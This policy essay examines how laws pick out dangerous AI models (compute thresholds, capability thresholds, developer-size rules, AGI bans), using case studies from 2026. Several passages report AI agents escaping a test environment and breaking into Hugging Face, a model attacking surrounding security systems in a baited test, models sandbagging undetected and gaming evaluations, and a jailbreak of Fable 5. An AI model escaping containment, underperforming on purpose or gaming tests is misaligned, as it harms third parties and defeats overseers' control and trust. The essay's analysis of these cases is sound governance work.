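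Wang and colleagues suggest another way to prevent harm, which is to look at every step that leads to it. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs an idea, then the genetic data for a pathogen, then materials, a laboratory and a means of spreading it. Governments can screen orders for dangerous biological materials and license the people who handle them. AI may make the early steps much easier by supplying knowledge, so cutting details from published papers will probably stop working. Restricting access to laboratories will still work, whether the person seeking access got help from a chatbot, an AGI or a textbook.

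This is good advice where an attacker has to pass through a physical bottleneck, and governments can follow it without defining AI. Cyberattacks have fewer such bottlenecks, because the attacker may need only a computer and a capable model. Better security for the targets would help, but there are millions of targets and only a few companies that build the most capable models, so rules for those companies can add more protection here.

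## How well training compute identifies the models of concern

The laws in Europe and the American states rely mainly on training compute to decide which general-purpose models need the closest supervision. One advantage of using training compute as a stand-in for ability is that developers can estimate it before training. Large training runs are also expensive, so a high threshold exempts students and small companies. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that Anthropic used 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's chief executive said the training cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

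Training compute has also been a fairly good guide to general ability, at least among models of the same generation. When a developer doesn't disclose the figure, Epoch AI often estimates it from the model's benchmark scores. In a check on models with known training compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That error is small for a quantity that can differ a hundredfold between models, but it matters near a legal threshold. Alibaba trained Qwen-2.5 72B with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold for systemic risk, yet the model performed like one trained with 1.5 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, because their scores may depend on training compute in a different way.

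### Counting the operations

The six in the rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × N × D comes from the way a network learns. For each token, the network uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

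This model would be above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and below California's of 10^26. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is about this size, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A developer would need to train a 400-billion-parameter model on about 42 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold.

In a "mixture of experts" model, only part of the network works on each token, so N in the formula should include only the parameters used for each token. Kimi K3, a mixture of experts from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters in total, and using that total as N would overestimate its training compute. Developers know the right values of N and D, but many keep them secret, so outsiders have to guess.

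### The same ability for less computing

Developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computing. If the amount they need falls by a factor of g every year, then matching a model that took C₀ operations will require, after t years:

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

With g = 3, three years after a 10^26 FLOP training run, matching its results would take only 10^26 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Someone could then match a model at California's threshold, including in the capabilities that worried legislators, without reaching even the EU's lower threshold.

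The factor of three comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which covered pretraining from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates between about three and four, including a guess by Dario Amodei. Other recent estimates vary much more. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho now guesses about 10 for all stages of training together, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

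MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls. It considers only models that reached some level with less training compute than any model before them. The median across levels is a 16-fold drop per year, and a weighted average is 60-fold. At the other extreme, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates a drop of about 1.6-fold per year when the data and model size stay the same.

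| Estimate | Yearly factor | FLOP needed after three years to match a 10^26 model |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach: fixed data and model size | 1.6 | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024: pretraining only | 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Epoch AI: all training, best guess | 10 | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| MIRI: median | 16 | 2.4 × 10^22 |
| MIRI: weighted average | 60 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

A law should use one of the broader measures, because a developer trying to match an older model can use better data and post-training as well as better algorithms. A factor of three is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. At a factor of ten, developers could match a model at California's threshold of 10^26 with the EU's 10^25 after one year. The highest estimate probably can't hold for three years, though, because developers would then be able to match a 10^26 model with less than half the computing that OpenAI used in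 2019 for GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic.

Two sets of experiments suggest that small developers gain less than these numbers imply. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and data of different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model design reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together, they reduced it by a factor of about 44, or 1.9 per year. Patel and Han used at most 10^19 FLOP per model and left out post-training, so the largest models may have gained much more.

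*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues) tried to reproduce an estimated 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Its small-scale experiments could account for less than a hundredfold, and much of the rest depended on using far more compute. For instance, the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. This supports the case for compute thresholds, because a team with few chips can't get the full benefit of a method that works best on a huge cluster.

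Progress may have sped up since these studies. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models, a measure of how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. But larger training runs can lower the loss as well as better methods can. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up, applying two years of accumulated research at once. If so, training compute would still explain a good part of the faster decline.

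### Gains after pretraining

A developer can also make a model much more capable without a larger pretraining run. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The scores appear to be from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. That 22-point gain is larger than the 17-point gap between o3 and GPT-6 Astra, which led the index in September 2026 with 166 (Epoch AI, *AI software progress*).

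OpenAI's newer models were not always larger, either. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, pretraining GPT-5 would have required about 10^27 FLOP if OpenAI had continued the trend of earlier GPT models, but it used less pretraining compute than for the previous model. Mowshowitz concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Large runs still matter, since pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3.

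California's law counts the operations a developer uses for later fine-tuning, but some of those operations add far more ability than others. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, early reasoning models achieved the same results on science and mathematics tests with roughly a tenth of the computing.

None of the thresholds counts the computing a model uses when it answers a question. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^26 if it can make many attempts or reason for longer. Suppose a model finds a way into a certain computer on 5% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is:

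1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 0.99

The attacker doesn't need to judge which attempt was best, because only a successful one gets in. Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games with the standard harness likewise more than tripled when testers let it reason for longer, without more training. Unlike training, the extra computing costs money every time, so it is more practical for one valuable target than for a million low-value ones.

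### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on a strong model's answers to many questions. The weaker model can pick up abilities that were expensive to develop the first time. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes the evidence as patchy but concludes that distillation can probably cut the computing needed several-fold for broad ability and by much more for a narrow skill.

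The additional training can take very little compute. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distill the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Training a student model with 32 billion parameters on that text once takes 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9), or about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a thousandth of a percent of California's threshold. The student must already be a competent model, and its pretraining takes much more compute than this. But if its developer has released it for anyone to use, the person doing the distillation doesn't have to repeat that pretraining.

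Small distilled models lose much of their teacher's ability. On a set of hard science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, while models distilled from it scored 62.1% with 32 billion parameters and 33.8% with 1.5 billion. Ho would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. He also thinks distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in general use, and that developers will probably still need to do their own reinforcement learning.

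Distillation also requires a stronger model to learn from, so it mainly helps followers. A compute threshold is therefore better at identifying the first developer to reach a dangerous ability than those who copy it. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and its speculative guess for OpenAI's o1, the first model of this kind, is 4 × 10^25. If both numbers are right, o1 was above the EU's threshold, while R1, which came close to o1 on some tests within months, was below it. Distillation may explain only part of the difference.

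### The same base model with different dangers

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro shows that a dangerous ability can vary widely between models of nearly the same scale. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model, released in October 2026, has the same 2.8-trillion-parameter base as its predecessor, Kimi K3, and differs mainly in post-training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot lowered the new model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81% by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. K3 had scored only 33%.

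A law based on the number of training operations would have given regulators little reason to treat these versions differently. Choosing different data changed the score by almost ten points. Further post-training had a much larger effect and more than doubled the older model's score, even with the cyberattack material removed. Removing that material was a useful precaution by Moonshot, but the model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

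Because Moonshot planned to publish the weights, other people could also try to undo the precaution by training the model on the missing material. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so someone could restore the hacking ability and stay far below the EU's one-third limit for companies that adapt a model.

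### How many models cross each line

Nobody has a complete count of the models above each threshold. Epoch AI's list, which ends in about mid-2025, has 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might have. Only two had estimates above 10^26. They were xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. For later dates there are forecasts, such as these from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), with a likely range in brackets:

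| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected a lower figure of 10 notable models above 10^26 by 2026. A reasonable guess for December 2026 is therefore 50 to 120 models above the EU's threshold and 10 to 40 above the American one.

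Some of these models are no longer remarkable. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train and is still above the EU's threshold, although models trained with much less compute now outperform it. Over time, a fixed threshold covers more models that deserve little attention and misses more that deserve a lot.

### Moving the line

Regulators can update a threshold, but these two faults call for moving it in opposite directions. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models with less compute, the threshold has to come down. A regulator who wants to supervise only a few exceptional models would have to raise it.

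Whether officials should lower or raise the threshold depends on which danger worries them. If they know which ability they fear, and the first model to have it took 10^26 FLOP, they should lower the threshold as methods improve. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three a year, the threshold would be 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP after three years and would probably cover well over a hundred models. If officials are more worried about abilities that nobody has seen yet, they should raise the threshold so that it stays near the largest models. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* defines a frontier model as one of the ten largest by training compute when it comes out, so its threshold rises automatically as models grow. This works well for a database, but in a law it would leave developers unsure of their duties, because they couldn't tell whether they were in the top ten without knowing their rivals'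 secret figures.

Another option is "effective compute", which multiplies the number of operations by the gain in efficiency since some starting date. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions it as a way to account for better algorithms. But a regulator would have to choose a yearly rate for that gain, and companies could easily dispute the choice, because after three years the highest and lowest estimates above give results that differ by a factor of more than 50,000.

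Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI would measure the result of pretraining instead of its size. In Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he proposes pretraining loss as a shared measure for safety standards. If a base model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position i of a text with n tokens, its loss is:

L = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

A model that predicts text better has a lower loss, whether its developer used more chips, cleaner data or a better design. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that one METR employee, speaking personally, called loss a much better measure than compute alone for this reason. But loss is hard to compare between companies because they divide text into tokens differently and train on different data.

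Pretraining compute also leaves out reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). By this measure, GPT-4o and o3 would look almost the same. Lorica, drawing on Anthropic's account, adds that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

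An updated compute threshold still targets general-purpose machine learning, since it applies to large training runs. A loss-based threshold is tied even more closely to this paradigm because it makes sense only for models that learn by prediction.

### Compute as a first filter

Both *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* and Ansari would keep compute thresholds but use them only to decide which models need a closer look. The regulator would then rely on tests of dangerous abilities. A hacking test can distinguish Kimi K3 from K3.1 Pro, whereas training compute hardly can.

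The compute threshold should be fairly low, because testing can clear a harmless model above it, but a dangerous model below it would go untested. Based on the forecasts above, a threshold of 10^25 instead of 10^26 would select about 53 more models at the end of 2026. If testing one model cost $1 million, an invented figure, testing these additional models would cost $53 million. Anthropic spends about twice that much on computing and infrastructure each day, based on the nearly $10 billion that Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports for the third quarter of 2026. The expense is therefore a weak argument for the higher threshold, although a small developer might need help paying for its own tests.

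The tests have weaknesses too. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. A test result also becomes outdated if the developer does more post-training or lets the model reason for much longer. A law would have to specify when developers must repeat the tests and how much computing the model may use to answer.

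Regulators could also supervise that computing directly. Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict it and found that companies already use the technology behind fifteen of them. But none would be adequate against a highly capable state that ran a model itself, and controls at a cloud company do little about a model that someone runs at home.

This arrangement uses a compute filter to target the paradigm and tests to target particular abilities. It keeps the early notice that makes compute attractive. It would need a provision, like the one in the EU's rules, for powerful models that fall below the compute threshold.

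### Rules for large developers

A law can also cover any developer above a certain size, whatever the size of its individual models. The American states partly do this by tying their heaviest duties to a developer's revenue. Spending on computing might be a better test, since a laboratory can build powerful models before it sells much, but a spending threshold would also need revision. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and was spending at a rate of close to $40 billion a year by late 2026. Its spending was below a threshold of $1 billion a year in 2023 and would be many times above it now.

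The argument for such a rule is that one model's training run is only part of what a leading company does. Most of AI companies' spending on computing goes to experiments, according to Epoch AI. A company would keep the same duties if it moved its effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, or if it used its best model only for its own research. Some duties also belong naturally to a company, such as protecting whistleblowers and guarding model weights against theft. The law would have to count a developer's affiliates together, or a large company could avoid the rule by putting each project into a small subsidiary.

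Developer-based rules do less about developers who trail the leaders. Epoch AI doubts that companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can fully keep up, but thinks distillation narrows the gap. Retraining a published model to restore its hacking ability costs very little. These rules therefore best suit dangers that appear first at the richest companies, such as AI that speeds up AI research. Governments would still need tests or rules on use for models that spread more widely.

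A rule for large developers only indirectly targets today's way of building general-purpose models, which typically involves huge spending on computing. Once the rule covered a company, its duties could extend to a model the company built in an entirely different way. A small team using such a method would still fall outside the rule.

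## What led companies and governments to restrict models in 2026

Companies and the US government restricted several leading models in 2026. Most of the stated reasons concerned hacking, and one was a break-in that had already happened. Nobody said they restricted a model because it was AGI or because its training had used too much compute.

| 2026 | Restriction | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic keeps its Mythos model from wide release | Its hacking ability |
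| June 12 | The Commerce Department bars foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Possible use by foreign military intelligence |
| June 26 | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to selected customers at the government's request | Security concerns, reportedly about cyberattacks |
| After a July break-in | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | Its agents had broken into another company's systems |
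| August 7 | OpenAI pauses some internal work on GPT-6 Astra | It can't rule out "critical" hacking ability |
| September 3 | OpenAI releases Astra but limits its most advanced hacking abilities to a few testers | Astra has reached the "critical" level |

The Astra launch is the most informative case because AGI was a prominent topic at the time. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported Greg Brockman's remarks about AGI alongside the limits on access, which OpenAI had imposed because of the model's hacking ability. OpenAI didn't cite AGI as a reason for the limits, nor did it cite the size of Astra's training run, its largest so far, which used more than 100,000 chips.

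These cases show that people could decide to restrict a model without first agreeing on whether it was AGI. They are much weaker evidence of how a law based on AGI would have worked, because officials had no such law to invoke. They also involve only two companies and one government, in a year when hacking was the most pressing worry. Stated reasons can differ from real ones, and nobody knows how many attacks the restrictions prevented.

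### OpenAI's "critical" level

Many AI companies have made if-then commitments to apply specified safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold, which is a stated level of ability in one dangerous domain, such as cyberattack. The companies test new models against these thresholds. OpenAI first published its thresholds in December 2023 in a policy called the Preparedness Framework, which covers biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself.

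OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach the "critical" level in cybersecurity. A model qualifies if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems and develop working attacks on them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at "high".

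On August 7 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was at the critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything Astra's agents did. A rule about AGI could also take effect when a developer "cannot rule out" AGI, but under the any-task definition the developer could rule it out by finding one cognitive task that a human can do and the model can't.

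*Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence OpenAI collected next. Astra had a perfect score on a public test of hacking skill, but it might have seen some of the answers during training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did well on that too, and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. Experts also had it attack a well-defended web browser and an operating system, and it found ways into both. On September 1 OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the critical level.

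The threshold is still vague, since people can disagree about how many systems count as "many" and how well defended they must be. But a working attack on a modern browser is strong evidence that a model is close to the threshold.

The threshold affected how OpenAI released Astra more than when. OpenAI released the model less than four weeks after the first warning, initially to a limited set of organizations, with paying subscribers to follow within days. Only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work. When testers tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some requests still got through, OpenAI also used automated filters and watched for suspicious accounts.

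OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided that its own safeguards were good enough, and it earns money when a model goes on sale. Aguilera Briones warned about this conflict of interest in definitions of AGI. A narrower definition doesn't remove the conflict, but a law could do so by giving the tests to somebody else.

Models may also learn to hide what they can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers told Astra to do badly on purpose, it could do so without the company's monitors detecting it. OpenAI also found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety rules. But a later model that underperformed without being told to could score below a threshold its abilities had passed, and it could fail a test for AGI in the same way.

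### Two biology thresholds and a laboratory trial

Anthropic has a lower threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons that people already know how to make, and a higher one for help with new weapons. In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that a more advanced model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

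With two thresholds, a company can add safeguards in stages. A model that can explain a known procedure is dangerous in a different way from one that can invent a weapon, and it will probably come earlier. A law triggered only by AGI would not apply to either model until it could also do every other cognitive task a human can.

A model that passes a biology test may still be of little use to a would-be attacker, who also has to do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a test of whether models help novices with that work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Over the summer of 2025, the participants attempted a series of laboratory tasks similar to steps needed to produce a virus.

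Only 5.2% of the people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, though this could also be due to chance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

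The trial is good evidence that AI models in mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence that the models didn't help, because so few people in either group finished. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant difference less than a third of the time. The trial also didn't test trained biologists, or novices using the much stronger models of late 2026.

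The trial suggests that the models of 2025 were less dangerous in this respect than their test scores implied. The biological safeguards that several companies added were still reasonable, because the companies had to decide before anyone had run such a trial. But a government that bases expensive restrictions on test scores should pay for more experiments like this one.

### A federal threshold that nobody can read

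On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order creates a category called the "covered frontier model" and classifies models by their "advanced cyber capabilities". The category's name resembles terms in state laws that use training compute, but the order sets no compute threshold. It also doesn't mention AGI.

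The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials and using classified tests. Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and help choose those partners. Nothing in this part of the order authorizes a mandatory license for new models.

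The order seems to target specific models, but outsiders can't tell which ones. It does not define "covered frontier model", as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. The government reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. In *The Many Open Questions* (October 2026), Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, was still asking which models it covered.

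Some secrecy makes sense, because a developer that knew the test questions could train a model to do well or badly on them. But the government could publish a description of the threshold without the questions, as OpenAI did with its critical level. A secret threshold fails Schuett's requirement that people be able to tell whether a case falls under a rule, even if the officials who wrote it find it precise.

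The Congressional Research Service also warns that the framework could miss models if their developers don't take part or if the criteria are too narrow. As written, the framework would not cover a model that was very good at designing pathogens but bad at hacking.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer and was for a small number of organizations that defend computer systems. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals, including its own employees, access to either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

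In his letter, Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to Freifeld's (2026) Reuters report on a copy of the letter. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details. The company understood that the real concern was a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards.

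According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same problems to other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including a small one of its own, could produce the same demonstration. If these results are right, the government withdrew Fable over something that people could already do with other products.

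Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter. The company didn't deny that the underlying model was dangerous. It described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Officials may have reasoned that only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using those abilities, and that somebody had just found a weakness in them.

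A threshold therefore has to account for what users can get from a model as well as what the model can do. Anthropic has begun work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale for rating jailbreaks. The draft scale rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much work an attack would still need, and how easily other people could find the method. The Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right.

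The legal basis for the order was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in a defined set of countries, yet barred all foreigners and didn't say which military uses he had in mind. Export law covers the release of technology, such as handing over source code, but someone who uses Fable over the internet sees only its answers, not its weights. The department could reply that a rival can use those answers to train a copy by distillation, but under its own rules, merely potential access to a technology is not a release.

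The head of the department's export control bureau later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not required to, according to S&P Global (2026). *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), in Small Wars Journal, summarizes law professor Alan Rozenshtein's conclusion that the government has enormous power over these models but no coherent standard for using it.

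On June 26 the Commerce Department let selected American organizations use Mythos again. It had evaluated "diversion risks" and found the safeguards appropriate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models that advance abilities relevant to national security.

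Politics may have played a part. Freifeld reports that the government had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Without a published standard, nobody can check whether Lutnick would have treated another company the same way. A law that let officials withdraw any model they considered AGI would not fix this, because they would have at least as much discretion in deciding what counts as AGI.

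### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, the White House asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to only a small group of customers at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The reason was "security concerns", specifically about cybersecurity, according to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reported that officials wanted intelligence agencies to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model.

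The government restricted GPT-5.6 Sol even though OpenAI had rated it "high" rather than "critical", the top level of OpenAI's scale. This suggests that the government and OpenAI were using different thresholds, or that the government was not using a fixed one.

Accounts of the government's role differ. OpenAI said it had told the government which partners were taking part, while Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the government had to clear customers first. When the limits ended in July, a White House official denied that OpenAI had needed approval, telling Axios, "No such permission is required or granted" (*Scoop*, 2026).

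Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the system is voluntary "in name only", because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. This convincingly explains the pressure on OpenAI, although nobody has shown that the government would have punished a refusal. Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but wants Congress to grant that power only temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

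### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents, while taking a test of hacking ability, had escaped from the test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. This happened about two months before Brockman welcomed people to the AGI era. The break-in harmed another company regardless of whether any law or contract classified the agents as AGI.

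The break-in also came before any OpenAI model had officially reached the critical level. OpenAI says that Astra was the first to reach it and was not involved in the break-in. A capability threshold can therefore also take effect too late, especially if a company takes its strongest precautions only at the top level.

OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in, which implies that the agents were working without them. A rule that applies only when a company releases a model would not have covered this danger, and neither would a law that exempts models used only for research. OpenAI now treats unauthorized actions by its own models as a separate risk from misuse by criminals, and applies safeguards against both during development.

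After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it improved isolation and monitoring. It held back one large training run until August 28. It also built a baited test to see whether a model given a very hard hacking task would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, also responded to what the agents had done, using the break-in to argue for a legal power to shut models down.

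### Dangers that nobody has listed

The main objection to capability thresholds is that they cover only the dangers someone thought of in advance. OpenAI's list has a handful of entries, and the executive order has one. Suppose a model were extremely good at persuading bank employees to move money. It might pass every test for hacking and weapons, and no threshold would require the company to act. A rule based on generality would not need a list, because a model that can do nearly everything can probably also do the harmful things nobody has named. Morris and colleagues suggest that dangers rise as a model's weakest abilities improve, which would support such a rule if correct.

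This is a good argument for watching general-purpose models broadly, but not for using the any-task definition as a trigger, because unlisted dangers can also appear before AGI. The persuasive model could empty many bank accounts while still failing at some unrelated task.

Rules for general-purpose AI can provide some protection against unlisted dangers without waiting for AGI. Guarding a model's weights, isolating it during tests and monitoring what its agents do are useful whatever the danger turns out to be. Developers can also report accidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that the EU's reporting duty is valuable partly because regulators can learn from the reports about "unknown unknowns", dangers they had no other way to discover.

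A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows how much reporting might add. Suppose 70% of serious dangers are on a company's list, and its tests detect 90% of those. The chance that it catches a given danger before release is:

0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63

Suppose half of the dangers the tests miss cause a minor accident first, and somebody reports the accident and fixes the problem. This prevents another 0.5 × 0.37, or about 19%, of serious harms, so the company and its regulator together prevent about 82%. Tests that never failed would raise the original 63% only to 70%, because even a perfect test for hacking can't detect a model's ability to commit fraud.

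A government could also keep an emergency power for unlisted dangers. Lutnick's order shows how fast and how arbitrary such a power can be. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Under such a process, an official could withdraw a model for a few weeks because of an unexpected danger, if the official explained the danger and a court could review the evidence.

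Reporting and emergency powers help little if the first accident is a catastrophe, because they depend on people surviving a warning and noticing the danger in time. A system far more capable than people at almost everything might do well on every test and then cause irreversible harm in a way that nobody had listed. The objection is much stronger for superintelligence than for the models that companies and officials restricted in 2026. A government that takes this possibility seriously has a reason to limit general ability before anyone builds such a system.

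## Proposals to restrict AGI or superintelligence itself

Some researchers and legislators want governments to ban AGI or superintelligence by name. They mainly fear that people will lose control of a system that matches or exceeds them at nearly everything, and be unable to correct the mistake.

Current laws on general-purpose AI do not forbid that outcome. In California, for example, a developer may build as capable a model as it likes if it publishes a safety framework and reports serious incidents. Suppose a company releases twenty models in a row, each slightly more capable than the last, and each has a 1% chance (an invented figure) of being the one that escapes human control. A regulator who judged each model separately might accept a 1% risk every time. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of the twenty escapes is:

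1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18

The regulator would have permitted an 18% risk without deciding to. A rule that names the outcome gives officials a reason to consider what the whole series is leading to.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give a further reason in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They think a ban on superintelligence could not survive even one failure, because a single system anywhere could threaten everybody. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, succeeded even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea built nuclear weapons. Nobody can predict how much training would produce superintelligence, so Scher and colleagues want governments to stop well short of that amount.

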